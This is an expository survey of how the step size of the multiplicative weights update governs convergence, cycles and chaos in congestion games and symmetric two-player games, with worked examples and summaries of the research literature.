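# Step size and stability when several agents learn by multiplicative weights

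## The update rule, the games and what counts as chaos

The multiplicative weights update (MWU) is a rule for choosing repeatedly from a fixed set of actions. An agent using it assigns a probability to each action, sees after every round how much loss each action caused or would have caused, and moves probability from actions with higher losses to those with lower losses. The step size η, often called the learning rate, sets how strongly a single round's losses change the probabilities. Computer scientists use the rule for prediction and optimization, and game theorists use it as a model of how people, firms or programs adapt to one another.

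When several agents learn this way at once, each agent's costs depend on what the others do, which changes as they learn. Their play may settle at an equilibrium, cycle around it, or wander without repeating. In some games the step size determines which of these happens, but in others play under the plain rule does not settle, however small the fixed step size.

Researchers in several fields arrived at the rule independently. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, trace its history in learning theory from Nick Littlestone's Winnow algorithm through the Weighted Majority algorithm of Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth to Hedge, the exponential version by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. They also cite a forerunner from early 1950s game theory called fictitious play, in which each player makes the best reply to the others' past frequencies. Chastain, Livnat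 and colleagues (2012), in *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution*, showed that when fitness differences are tiny, the standard equations for gene frequencies in a sexual population are a linear form of the same update. In this game, the genes are the players, the variants of each gene are its actions, and all players share one payoff, the fitness of the organism.

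### The rule

Suppose there are n actions, and in the current round action i has probability pᵢ and cost cᵢ. MWU multiplies each probability by exp(−ηcᵢ), then divides by the total so that the new probabilities again add up to one:

new pᵢ = pᵢ exp(−ηcᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(−ηcⱼ)

With two actions there is a simpler way to write this. Let p be the probability of the first action, so that its odds are p/(1−p). The dividing total cancels out of the odds, and the update just multiplies them by exp(−η(c₁−c₂)). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a subtraction:

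new log-odds = old log-odds − η × (c₁ − c₂)

When the log-odds are zero, p = 1/2, and when they are positive, the first action is more likely. After many rounds, the log-odds equal their starting value minus η times the accumulated cost difference, so costs from the first and latest rounds count equally.

For example, let p = 0.6 be the probability of the first action, with η = 1 and costs of 0.8 for the first action and 0.3 for the second. The initial log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The first action costs 0.5 more than the second, so the log-odds fall by 0.5 to −0.095. After one round, p is therefore 0.476, and the first action is slightly less likely than the second.

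Only the product of step size and cost enters the formula, so doubling every cost has the same effect as doubling η. A step size of 10 therefore means little without the units of cost. Many papers instead multiply each probability by (1−ε) raised to the power of the cost, which is the same rule with η = ln(1/(1−ε)).

### Letting the step size go to zero

For small η, exp(−ηcᵢ) is close to 1 − ηcᵢ, with an error of order η². The dividing total is close to 1 − ηc̄ in the same sense, where c̄ is the average cost Σⱼ pⱼcⱼ. Putting the two together gives

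new pᵢ − pᵢ = η pᵢ (c̄ − cᵢ) + terms of order η²

Now let each round take η units of time, divide by η, and let η go to zero. What remains is a differential equation:

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (c̄ − cᵢ)

This is the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978 as a model of biological populations. An action's share grows when its cost is below the average and shrinks when its cost is above it. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos derive the equation with payoffs instead of costs in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (2024).

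The example above shows roughly how accurate the approximation is. The average cost is 0.6, so p falls at a rate of 0.12 under the equation. Following that slope in a straight line for one round predicts p = 0.6 − 0.12η.

| Step size η | Log-odds after one round | New p under MWU | Straight-line prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.355 | 0.588 | 0.588 |
| 1 | −0.095 | 0.476 | 0.480 |
| 10 | −4.595 | 0.010 | −0.600 |

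At η = 10 the prediction is not even a probability.

Over a fixed stretch of time, MWU stays near the path of the replicator equation if η is small enough. A stretch of length S contains S/η rounds, and each round adds an error of order η², so the total error is of order η. The constant in front grows with S, often exponentially. Theorems on such limits carry the same restriction. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), for example, states one for a related rule, cross-learning, that holds "over any fixed finite time horizon". If the step size is held fixed instead, MWU may eventually move away from the replicator path for good.

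Two learning rules can have the same limit as the step size η goes to zero and still behave differently in the long run, as Falniowski and Mertikopoulos show for a congestion game with two actions. In this game, the replicator equation leads to equilibrium from every start at which both actions have positive probability. MWU does the same when η is below a threshold, but not above it. The linear rule, which multiplies each action's weight by one plus η times its payoff, also has the replicator equation as its limit, but it converges at every step size. The difference comes from the η² terms, which vanish in the limit.

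Many writers call MWU "the discrete replicator", but Edhan and Hellman (2025), in *Game changing mutation*, object that it is not a discrete approximation of the replicator equation in the regime that Chastain and colleagues study in their biological work. This is the regime where the rule's performance guarantee applies.

### Two kinds of game

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. A strategy may be a single action or a set of probabilities over actions.

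In a congestion game, the cost of an option rises with the number of agents using it. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) uses the smallest example, in which two agents each put a ball into one of two bins. Each agent's cost is half the number of balls in its bin, so it is 1/2 if the agent is alone and 1 if both choose the same bin. In two of the game's three equilibria the agents use different bins, and in the third each agent picks a bin by tossing a fair coin.

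Every congestion game has a potential function, a number that falls whenever one agent lowers its own cost by switching. Here, the potential is the sum over all bins of the bin's cost at each load from one ball up to its actual load. It equals 1 when the balls are apart and 3/2 when they are together. An agent that leaves a shared bin for an empty one lowers both its own cost and the potential by 1/2. Since the potential cannot fall forever, agents that take turns improving must eventually stop, and they stop at an equilibrium.

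MWU agents update simultaneously. If both leave the shared bin in the same round, they meet again in the other one, and the potential is still 3/2. Palaiopanos and colleagues attribute the instability to this. Each agent moves in the right direction, but with a large step size they move so far that they cancel each other's gains.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The standard example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a coin if the sides match, and the second wins it if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to play each side with probability 1/2. The game has no potential function because the loser would always do better by switching sides, so players who take turns switching cycle through the four combinations endlessly. Unlike in the two-bin example, instability here therefore does not depend on simultaneous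 moves or large steps.

### Regret, and two senses of convergence

Much of the standing of MWU rests on a guarantee about regret, which is the agent's total cost minus the total cost of the best single action in hindsight. For costs between 0 and 1 and equal starting probabilities, de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, give the standard bound for a fixed step size:

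regret after T rounds ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/8

The proof compares the agent's expected cost in each round with a "mix loss", −(1/η) ln Σⱼ pⱼ exp(−ηcⱼ). Over all rounds, the mix losses sum to a single expression in the actions' final total costs, and this sum exceeds the best action's total by at most (ln n)/η. In each round the expected cost exceeds the mix loss by at most η/8, by an inequality due to Hoeffding. Adding these differences over T rounds gives the bound (ln n)/η + ηT/8. The first term, which shrinks as η grows, comes from starting without knowing which action is good, and the second comes from reacting too strongly to each round. The constants differ between texts. For instance, the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a cruder inequality and has ηT/2 as the second term.

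The two terms balance at η = √(8 ln n / T), where the bound becomes √(T ln n / 2). With two actions and 1,000 rounds, the step size is about 0.074 and the regret is at most 18.6, or less than 0.02 per round. At η = 10, the second term alone is 1,250, which is more than any agent could lose in 1,000 rounds, so the bound is uninformative. If η stays fixed while T grows, the bound on average regret levels off at η/8. An agent must shrink the step size over time to bring this bound to zero.

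The bound holds for any sequence of costs, even one chosen by an adversary, but it does not determine how the probabilities evolve. If all players in a game have vanishing regret, the frequencies of their joint play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which is larger than the set of Nash equilibria and can include very poor play. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos cite a result by Yannick Viossat and Andriy Zapechelnyuk that players can have negative regret at all times while using only strictly dominated strategies, meaning those for which some alternative is better whatever the other players do.

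Claims of convergence can therefore refer to either the last iterate, which is the set of strategies that the agents play in the latest round, or the time average, which is the mean of their strategies over all rounds so far. In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret is enough to make the time averages an approximate equilibrium, since neither player can gain more by deviating from them than the sum of the two players' average regrets. The last iterate can still move away from equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán ran MWU against itself on rock-paper-scissors with η = 0.1, starting near the equilibrium of one third each, and measured the distance from equilibrium by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions coincide. Over 2,000 rounds, the sum of the two players' divergences rose from 0.036 to 1.202, and the first player's probability of rock went from 0.40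 to 0.138. The time average still converged. Under the replicator equation, the players would have circled the equilibrium with the sum of their divergences unchanged, so this is another case in which the continuous-time limit fails to predict long-run behavior, this time at a small step size.

### Fixed points, cycles and period doubling

When costs depend only on the current probabilities, one round of MWU is a function f that takes today's probabilities to tomorrow's, and the long run is a matter of applying f over and over. The two bins show how this works. Suppose both agents start with the same probability p of using bin 1. The expected cost of bin 1 is then (1+p)/2 and that of bin 2 is (2−p)/2, a difference of p − 1/2. The agents make identical updates, so they stay identical, and a single equation covers both:

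new log-odds = old log-odds − η(p − 1/2)

A fixed point is a value that the update leaves unchanged. Here p = 1/2 is a fixed point, and so are p = 0 and p = 1, because an action with probability zero stays at zero when multiplied. A fixed point of MWU therefore need not be a Nash equilibrium.

A fixed point of a one-variable map f attracts nearby starts if the slope of f there is below 1 in absolute value, and repels them if it is above 1. Near p = 1/2, a deviation of d in probability is a deviation of about 4d in log-odds. The update subtracts ηd and leaves (4−η)d, which is (1−η/4)d in probability. So the slope is 1 − η/4, and each round multiplies a small deviation by this factor. At η = 2 the slope is 0.5, and the deviation halves every round. At η = 6 it is −0.5, so play overshoots to the other side but lands closer each time. At η = 10 it is −1.5, and every overshoot is larger than the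 one before. The boundary in this example is at η = 8, where the slope is −1.

Deviations cannot grow forever, because p stays between 0 and 1. Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that at η = 10 almost all identical starts end in a cycle of length two. Solving the equation puts the two points of the cycle at about p = 0.855 and p = 0.145. Both agents crowd into bin 1, then both into bin 2, and so on without end. Their time average is exactly 1/2, the equilibrium, although no single round comes within 0.35 of it. (The identical start matters. If the agents begin with slightly different probabilities, the difference grows near p = 1/2, and with small steps they drift apart into separate bins, which is also an equilibrium.)

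The slope of a cycle is the product of the slopes of f at its points. For the cycle at η = 10 this product is about 0.06, so nearby starting points converge to the cycle very quickly. In many maps, the slope of the two-round cycle falls past −1 as the step size rises. The cycle then loses its stability, typically to a cycle of four rounds, which later gives way to one of eight. These period doublings usually occur at ever closer step sizes that approach a finite limit, beyond which chaos appears. With two identical bins the process stops at two rounds, since Falniowski and Mertikopoulos find that an attracting two-round cycle persists at every larger step size. When the two options differ, as in a game with two unequal routes, a large enough step size produces chaos.

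### Two meanings of chaos

Proofs of chaos in this literature usually use a theorem from "Period Three Implies Chaos" (Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke, 1975). If a continuous map F of an interval into itself has a point a with F(F(F(a))) ≤ a < F(a) < F(F(a)), then F has cycles of every length. Any cycle of length three also suffices. Under the same condition, there is an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close together infinitely often, and infinitely often move apart by at least some minimum distance. Li-Yorke chaos is the existence of such a set.

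To see why, let b = F(a) and c = F(b). The map stretches the interval from a to b across the interval from b to c, and stretches the interval from b to c across both. Because F is continuous, some starting point therefore visits the two intervals in any given order, provided that the order never has two consecutive rounds in the first interval. Repeating orders lead to the cycles. Uncountably many orders never repeat, and Li and Yorke built the set from these.

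*Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) contains an explicit example for MWU. It is a two-action congestion game with cost difference 3p − 0.7, which puts the equilibrium at p = 7/30, and the step size is 7. Play that starts at p = 0.000198 goes to 0.0258, then to 0.674, then back to 0.000198. Three subtractions in log-odds are enough to check this period-three cycle, which implies chaos by the theorem.

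Physicists more often use "chaos" to mean sensitive dependence on the starting point. The Lyapunov exponent λ measures this sensitivity. It is the average, over all points that a run visits, of the logarithm of the absolute slope of f. If λ is positive, a tiny gap between two runs grows by a factor of e^λ per round on average until it is no longer tiny.

Neither property alone shows that a typical run looks irregular. An uncountable set can have length zero, and a starting point picked at random then has probability zero of falling in it. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, using a congestion game with two routes. Let b be the share of traffic on route 1 at which both routes cost the same. If b is a fraction k/n in lowest terms and the step size is large enough, almost every starting point leads to a cycle of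 n rounds. When b = 1/3, the cycle has length three, so the map is chaotic by Li and Yorke's theorem, even though almost every run ends up repeating the same three numbers.

A positive Lyapunov exponent can mislead because it describes only one run. With step size 7, the slopes along the three-round cycle multiply to about −1.7, which gives an exponent of roughly 0.18 even though the run is perfectly periodic. Nobody would observe this run for long, because the smallest error pushes play off the cycle. Predicting what an observer would see requires the exponent for almost all starts, or at least for a set of starts with positive length. Even then, a slight change in η can change the answer, because step sizes with stable cycles lie between the chaotic ones. For that reason, *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* bases its claim of chaos on the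 explicit cycle and not on an estimated exponent.

For some parameter values in the two-route game, Bielawski and colleagues find numerical evidence of irregular play from typical starts, with visits that spread over whole intervals in stable proportions. For other values, the long-run behavior depends on the starting point. At one pair of values they find a cycle of four rounds and a cycle of six, each attracting its own share of starts. When they shift b slightly, the four-round cycle can give way to irregular motion while the six-round cycle remains, so a simulation from a single start would show only one of the two behaviors. In *Heterogeneity, Reinforcement Learning and Chaos in Population Games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues also urge caution with computer experiments, because a chaotic map usually has many possible long-run distributions. Simulated averages agree with the theoretical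 one when that distribution spreads over intervals instead of sitting on isolated points.

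## Exact analysis of a two-route game: the stability threshold and the route to chaos

The most detailed results on the effect of the step size are for a congestion game with two routes. Every day, a large number of drivers make the same trip, and each can take either route. They all learn by MWU with the same step size, and each takes route 1 with the same probability x. Because there are so many drivers, the share of traffic on route 1 is also x. This single number describes the state of the game, which makes an exact analysis possible, though the dynamics can still be chaotic.

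### From traffic costs to a map of one variable

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, let the cost of each route grow in proportion to the traffic on it. If the total traffic is N and the slopes are α and β, route 1 costs αNx and route 2 costs βN(1−x). The difference is

c₁ − c₂ = αNx − βN(1−x) = N(α+β)(x − b), where b = β/(α+β)

At x = b the routes cost the same and no driver gains by switching, so the equilibrium split b is the Nash equilibrium. In log-odds form, MWU subtracts η times the cost difference:

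new log-odds = old log-odds − a(x − b), where a = ηN(α+β)

The update therefore multiplies the odds x/(1−x) by exp(−a(x−b)). A probability equals its odds divided by one plus the odds, which gives the map

f(x) = x / (x + (1−x) exp(a(x−b)))

The step size, the traffic and the two cost slopes enter only through a and b. The equilibrium split b measures how lopsided the game is, and the effective step size a measures how strongly the crowd reacts to a cost difference. Doubling the traffic has the same effect on the dynamics as doubling the step size. Adding a fixed travel time to either route changes only b. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2024) note in *Interval maps mimicking circle rotations* that the same map, in other coordinates, describes two predators living on one prey.

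### The stability threshold

The slope calculation for the two bins carries over to any b. If x is off the equilibrium by a small amount d, the log-odds are off by about d/(b(1−b)), and the update subtracts ad. In probability, this leaves

new deviation ≈ (1 − k) × d, where k = ab(1−b)

Play near equilibrium behaves in one of three ways, depending on the local gain k. Each round multiplies a small deviation from equilibrium by about 1 − k. When b = 0.7, k = 0.21a. At a = 3, k is 0.63 and the multiplier is 0.37, so play approaches the equilibrium smoothly from one side. At a = 8, k is 1.68 and the multiplier is −0.68, so the crowd overshoots every round, but by less each time. At a = 12, k is 2.52 and the multiplier is −1.52, so each overshoot is about 1.5 times as large as the one before.

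The change from damped to growing overshoots comes at k = 2, which means

a = 2 / (b(1−b))

| Equilibrium split b | Threshold for a |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 9.5 |
| 0.9 | 22.2 |
| 0.99 | 202 |

An even split is the easiest to destabilize. When the probability of choosing a route is near 0 or 1, the same change in log-odds moves it much less, so a game with an uneven split tolerates a larger effective step size.

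The multiplier describes only small deviations. For a up to 4, the map f is increasing, and play approaches b from one side from any start strictly between 0 and 1. In *Family of chaotic maps from game theory* (2018), Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues conjectured that all such starts lead to b when a is at or below the threshold. The published version includes a theorem that play converges below the threshold, which Bielawski and colleagues cite in their 2026 work on natural invariant measures. So for this game, the threshold from the local calculation also applies globally, with play converging to b below it and b repelling nearby play above it.

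### Equal routes: one period doubling and no chaos

Above the threshold, the outcome depends on whether the two routes are alike. Consider first b = 0.5. For play to repeat after two rounds, the two changes in log-odds must cancel, so x + f(x) = 2b = 1. The two points of the cycle are therefore mirror images, and one round must turn the log-odds into their negative. This requires

2 × log-odds of x = a(x − 1/2)

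At a = 10 this gives the cycle seen earlier with the two bins. The log-odds of 0.855 are 1.775, and the update subtracts 10 × 0.355 = 3.55, which gives −1.775, or x = 0.145. The swings widen quickly as a passes the threshold of 8. The cycle runs between 0.22 and 0.78 at a = 9, and between 0.007 and 0.993 at a = 20, where nearly the whole crowd changes route every day.

Chotibut and colleagues proved that for every a above 8, this two-round cycle attracts all starts between 0 and 1 except the countably many that land exactly on 1/2. Their proof uses the symmetry of the game. Let g be the map that applies f and then swaps the names of the routes. Because the routes are alike, applying g twice is the same as applying f twice. Apart from the two end points, any state that returns to itself after two applications of g satisfies x + f(x) = 1, which makes it a fixed point of g. So g has no cycle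 of length two inside the interval. By a theorem of Oleksandr Sharkovsky, a continuous map of an interval that has any longer cycle must also have one of length two. Hence g has no cycles inside the interval beyond its fixed points, and every run that starts there converges to one of them. Every such run of f therefore converges to either the equilibrium or the two-round cycle.

The two-bin example of Palaiopanos and colleagues is this map with a = η, as long as both agents start with the same probability. The paper uses a step size ε that must lie between 0 and 1, and sets it to 1 − e^(−10), or about 0.99995. In exponential form this is η = 10, which is 25% above the threshold. An action of cost 1 keeps only about 0.005% of its weight after one round, before rescaling.

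### Unequal routes: from two rounds to three

When b = 0.7, the routes differ, and new kinds of behavior keep appearing as the step size increases. The table shows successive values of the map, starting from x = 0.2, for three values of a.

| Round | a = 8 | a = 12 | a = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.932 | 0.990 | 0.9998 |
| 2 | 0.681 | 0.756 | 0.932 |
| 3 | 0.713 | 0.613 | 0.117 |
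| 4 | 0.691 | 0.819 | 0.9999 |
| 5 | 0.706 | 0.521 | 0.974 |
| 6 | 0.696 | 0.903 | 0.136 |
| 7 | 0.703 | 0.449 | 0.9999 |
| 8 | 0.698 | 0.943 | 0.969 |
| Long run | 0.7 | 0.937, 0.463 | 0.9999, 0.971, 0.129 |

At a = 8 the overshoots die out. At a = 12 the run stays near the equilibrium for a few rounds, then moves away and settles into a two-round cycle. The product of the slopes of f at the cycle's two points is about −0.57, so runs that start near the cycle converge to it. The product reaches −1 at about a = 12.9, where the cycle becomes unstable. In simulations at b = 0.7, Chotibut and colleagues show a four-round cycle replacing it, and irregular play at a still larger a.

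At a = 20 the run ends in a cycle of three rounds, so the map is chaotic by the Li-Yorke theorem. By direct calculation, the first three-round cycle for b = 0.7 appears at about a = 17.9, nearly twice the stability threshold.

Chotibut and colleagues proved that this happens for every b other than 0.5 once a is large enough, with a bound that depends on b. The argument is short. After three rounds, the log-odds have changed by −a times the sum of (x−b), (f(x)−b) and (f(f(x))−b). The share x is therefore lower than at the start exactly when

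x + f(x) + f(f(x)) > 3b

Suppose b is below 1/2, and pick a start x between 3b − 1 and b. Route 1 then has the lower cost, so the crowd moves towards it, and f(x) approaches 1 as a grows. Since x + 1 is more than 3b, x + f(x) exceeds 3b for large enough a, and adding the third term keeps the sum above 3b. The share on route 1 therefore rises in the first round and is below its starting point after the third. By a known theorem on interval maps, this implies a cycle of length three. If b is above 1/2, the same argument works with the routes swapped. It fails at b = 1/2, because 3b − 1 and b are then equal and no start lies between them.

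A cycle of length three is a convenient test for chaos in this map, but chaos begins before a cycle of that length appears. Chotibut and colleagues also use topological entropy, which measures how fast the number of distinguishable runs grows with their length. They divide the states into those near equilibrium (A), those with too few drivers on route 1 (B) and those with too many (C), so each run becomes a string of letters. The borders are the two turning points of f, which exist when a is above 4. If play always settled at equilibrium, every string would eventually contain only A's. With positive entropy, the number of different strings of length n grows exponentially in n. For continuous maps of an interval, the entropy is positive exactly when some cycle has a length that is not a power of two, so it is zero while period doubling has produced only cycles of two, four or eight rounds.

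Palaiopanos and colleagues had found one chaotic case in 2017, again with two agents who start alike. Their bins have cost slopes of 0.25 and 0.35, and ε is 1 − e^(−40). For two agents with slopes α and β, the later work by Chotibut and colleagues gives a = η(α+β) and b = (2β−α)/(α+β), so here a = 24 and b = 0.75. After three rounds, a start of 0.4 has fallen by 0.158 and a start of 0.5 has risen by 0.496. By continuity, some start between them returns exactly to its original value after three rounds. The 2018 theorem extended this example to all two-agent games of this kind with an uneven equilibrium. It applies only when neither slope is more than twice the other, since otherwise b falls outside 0 to 1 and one bin is better whatever the other agent does.

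### What most starts do

In the table's third column, the map is chaotic by Li and Yorke's definition, but the run is periodic. For a above 4, the map has a negative Schwarzian derivative, which means that every attracting cycle must attract at least one of the two turning points. At a = 20 and b = 0.7, the turning points are 0.053 and 0.947. Both lead to the same three-round cycle, so no other attracting cycle exists, and the periodic run is not an accident of starting at 0.2.

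Bielawski and colleagues use circle rotations to explain why regular play returns at large a. When nearly everyone is on route 2, x is close to 0 and the log-odds rise by about ab. When nearly everyone is on route 1, they fall by about a(1−b). With b = 1/3, a fall is twice as large as a rise, so one day on route 1 and two days on route 2 bring the log-odds back to where they started. In general, if b = k/n in lowest terms, k falls and n−k rises cancel. If we divide the log-odds by a and join the ends of the range from b−1 to b, this motion becomes the rotation of a circle by k/n of a full turn.

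In an exact rotation, every start would repeat after n rounds, so no cycle would attract other starts. MWU departs from the rotation when the log-odds are close to zero, meaning the crowd is split between the routes. When log-odds are divided by a, the departure at any fixed distance from zero shrinks exponentially as a grows. The proof follows a short interval of starts for n rounds. The lower end returns higher than it began and the upper end returns lower, so some point between them returns exactly to where it started. The slopes along that point's path are below 1, so its n-round cycle is attracting. Both turning points converge to this cycle, and Bielawski and colleagues conclude that almost every start does too.

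The theorem holds for "sufficiently large" a, which can mean very large. At b = 3/11, the equilibrium loses stability at about a = 10, but at a = 83.3, about eight times as large, the paper's simulations still show a cycle of seven rounds instead of the predicted eleven. Similarly, at b = 7/10, the theorem predicts a ten-round cycle once a is large enough, but at a = 20 play repeats every three rounds, because days with a partly split crowd make up for the mismatch between rises of 14 and falls of 6.

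The ten-round cycle has appeared by a = 100. In *Strange bifurcation diagrams*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026) hold a at this value and vary b. They find an attracting ten-round cycle for a range of b around 3/10, which mirrors 7/10, and an attracting three-round cycle for a larger range around 1/3, so the regular behavior is not confined to exact fractions. Very close to 1/3, though, a tiny change in b moves the points of the cycle a long way, because three rounds of the map return a whole interval of starting points almost to where they began. These jumps look large in the diagrams, which plot the log-odds divided by a, but they would be hard to see in traffic counts, since log-odds of −10 and −30 both mean a practically empty route. Bielawski and colleagues also warn that rounding errors make such diagrams unreliable if a is too large.

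### Irregular play and two attractors at once

Between the stability threshold and the very large values of a, a typical run can be irregular. Simulation alone cannot establish this, because a cycle of a million rounds looks like irregular play. In their work on natural invariant measures, Bielawski and colleagues therefore look for values of a and b at which they can prove that there is no attracting cycle. They require the right turning point to reach the left one after two rounds, and the left one to land exactly on the equilibrium after three. Both turning points then end at the equilibrium, which repels nearby starts, so there can be no attracting cycle. A 1981 theorem by Michał Misiurewicz, one of the co-authors, then guarantees a long-run distribution spread over whole intervals, and this is the only such distribution the map has.

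The two conditions give two equations in the unknowns a and b. A numerical search finds a solution near a = 31.047 and b = 0.374875, but this could be an artefact of rounding. The paper therefore adds a check that doesn't require the exact solution. It computes the errors in both equations along the edges of a rectangle, with a from 27.5 to 40 and b from 0.25 to 0.5. As (a, b) goes once around the edges, the pair of errors loops around (0, 0). Because the errors are continuous functions of a and b, they must both be zero somewhere inside the rectangle, just as a continuous function that is negative at one end of an interval and positive at the other must be zero in between. This evidence is still numerical, but it relies on the signs of plotted curves rather than on values accurate to six decimal places.

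A map with two turning points can also have two attractors. In the earlier example of coexisting cycles, with a = 26 and b = 0.3868, the left turning point leads to the four-round cycle and the right one to the six-round cycle. The simulations suggest that for some values of a between 27 and 27.01, both attractors are irregular and occupy separate sets of intervals.

These kinds of behavior occur at nearly identical values of a and b. One diagram, which covers a from 32.02 to 32.1 and a range of b only 0.00005 wide, contains patches where both turning points reach the same cycle, where they reach different cycles, and where only one reaches a cycle. In *Strange bifurcation diagrams*, at a = 100, one of two runs moves from a 17-round cycle to a cycle of small intervals when b passes about 0.1064055, while the other stays on the 17-round cycle. Estimates of a and b from data would usually be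 too imprecise to predict which behavior will occur, even though the model has no randomness.

Nobody has proved how common the irregular cases are. For the best-known family of one-variable maps, x → rx(1−x), Mikhail Lyubich showed that almost every parameter value gives either an attracting cycle or a long-run distribution spread over intervals. Chotibut et al. and Bielawski et al. expect the same for the two-route game, but only by analogy.

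### Two agents with different starts

The results for a crowd do not carry over to two agents unless both start with exactly the same probability. Let x and y be the two agents' probabilities of using bin 1. Each agent's costs depend on where the other one goes, so the first reacts to y and the second to x:

new log-odds of x = old log-odds of x − a(y − b)

new log-odds of y = old log-odds of y − a(x − b)

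Subtracting one line from the other shows that the gap between the agents' log-odds grows by a(x−y) every round. The agent more likely to use bin 1 faces less competition there, so it has less reason to leave. Once the agents are on opposite sides of b, each moves further from the other every round. Chotibut and colleagues proved that, however large a is, two agents that start with different probabilities end up in separate bins.

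Along the two-round cycle at a = 10, each round multiplies a small gap between the agents' log-odds by 2.24, so a gap of one millionth grows to order one in about 17 rounds. The cycles and chaos of the 2017 paper therefore persist only if the agents start identically and compute without error. In the crowd model, they persist even when drivers differ, because all drivers see the same costs and the gap between any two drivers' log-odds stays constant. This makes the crowd a stronger example of instability than the pair of agents.

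*Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (Wang, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to all games with two players and two actions in which both players face the same payoffs. Let δ₁ be the advantage of action 1 over action 2 when the opponent plays action 1, and δ₂ the same advantage when the opponent plays action 2. Except for some degenerate games and starting points, the signs of δ₁ and δ₂, together with the starting point, determine MWU's long-run behavior.

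| Game | Start | Outcome | Condition on η |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action is always better (δ₁ and δ₂ have the same sign) | any | both play that action | none |
| Players gain by differing (δ₁ < 0 < δ₂) | unequal | one player on each action | none |
| Players gain by differing | identical | mixed equilibrium | η < 8/(\|δ₁\|+\|δ₂\|) |
| Players gain by matching (δ₁ > 0 > δ₂) | same side of the mixed equilibrium | both on one action | none |
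| Players gain by matching | opposite sides | one of the Nash equilibria | η < 8/(\|δ₁\|+\|δ₂\|) |

When players gain by differing and start from identical strategies, the update is the same map f as in the two-route game, with a = η(|δ₁|+|δ₂|) and b = δ₂/(|δ₁|+|δ₂|). The condition is therefore a < 8, where 8 is the two-route game's threshold at b = 1/2 and the lowest for any b. This condition is sufficient in every game of this kind, but stricter than necessary when b is not 1/2. If all payoffs lie between −1 and 1, any step size below 2 satisfies it.

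A step size above the bound can also prevent agreement in the matching case. Suppose two friends each get a payoff of 1 if they choose the same café and 0 otherwise. Then |δ₁|+|δ₂| = 2, and η = 5 gives a = 10. If one friend starts with a probability of 0.855 of choosing the first café and the other with 0.145, they swap these probabilities every round forever and usually choose different cafés. This cycle is as fragile as the one with the two bins, because it requires starting probabilities that add up to exactly 1.

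Wang and colleagues apply their theorem to two competing banks. Each bank can either accept customers with low credit scores at a high interest rate or accept only those with high scores at a low rate. The banks may end up with the same policy or divide the market, depending on the payoffs and where they start. The proof requires both players to use the same step size. The paper leaves open what happens with unequal step sizes and with more than two actions, where preliminary simulations converge in many cases but not all. The theorem also excludes games like matching pennies, whose only equilibrium is mixed, because every symmetric game with two actions has a pure equilibrium.

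### More than one dimension

Much of the exact theory depends on the state being a single number. In two dimensions, period three no longer implies chaos. For example, if a map rotates a disc by a third of a turn, every point except the center has period three, but the motion is not chaotic. Following two turning points is also no longer enough to find all attractors. Bielawski and colleagues list the long-run statistics of higher-dimensional games as an open problem and note that the distributions may be fractal.

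Chotibut and colleagues extended their proofs of Li-Yorke chaos in the 2019 paper to any number of parallel routes, to costs that grow as a power of traffic, and to games with many separate agents. Those theorems establish only that chaotic starting points exist, and in the two-agent game all of them lie on the line x = y.

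## What instability costs, and how large a step size it takes

In the two-route game, the average share of traffic on route 1 converges to the equilibrium split b at every step size, even when the daily shares cycle or behave chaotically. The swings still leave drivers worse off, because on a day with an uneven split most of them are on the crowded route.

### Why the average share is always b

Each round of MWU subtracts a(x − b) from the log-odds of x. Over n rounds this adds up to

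log-odds after n rounds = starting log-odds − a × [(x₀ − b) + (x₁ − b) + … + (xₙ₋₁ − b)]

The log-odds stay bounded. In each round, they fall by at most a(1−b) when x is above b and rise by at most ab when x is below b. Once they are between a(1−b) below their equilibrium value and ab above it, they never leave that range. The range has width a, so if the log-odds start inside it, the sum in brackets stays between −1 and 1, and the average share over n rounds is within 1/n of b. Starting outside the range adds a fixed amount to the sum, but its effect on the average also vanishes as n grows.

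Chotibut and colleagues published a version of this proof in 2018. It implies that the points of every cycle average to b, except for the cycles that stay at the end points 0 and 1. For b = 0.7, the two-round cycle at a = 12 and the three-round cycle at a = 20 both average to 0.7. The proof also answered an open question about whether any smooth map other than x → axe⁻ˣ has this property along with cycles of infinitely many lengths.

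*Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument to a family of rules in which agents minimize their total past cost plus a penalty that favors even probabilities. MWU is the member whose penalty is negative entropy. Other penalties replace the log-odds with another function of x that also goes to infinity at the two ends, and the same sum appears.

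When costs are not linear, the average traffic need not equal the equilibrium traffic. But the log-odds still add up all past cost differences, so the average difference between the two routes' costs goes to zero. Chotibut and colleagues proved this for costs that grow as a power of traffic.

### What the swings cost

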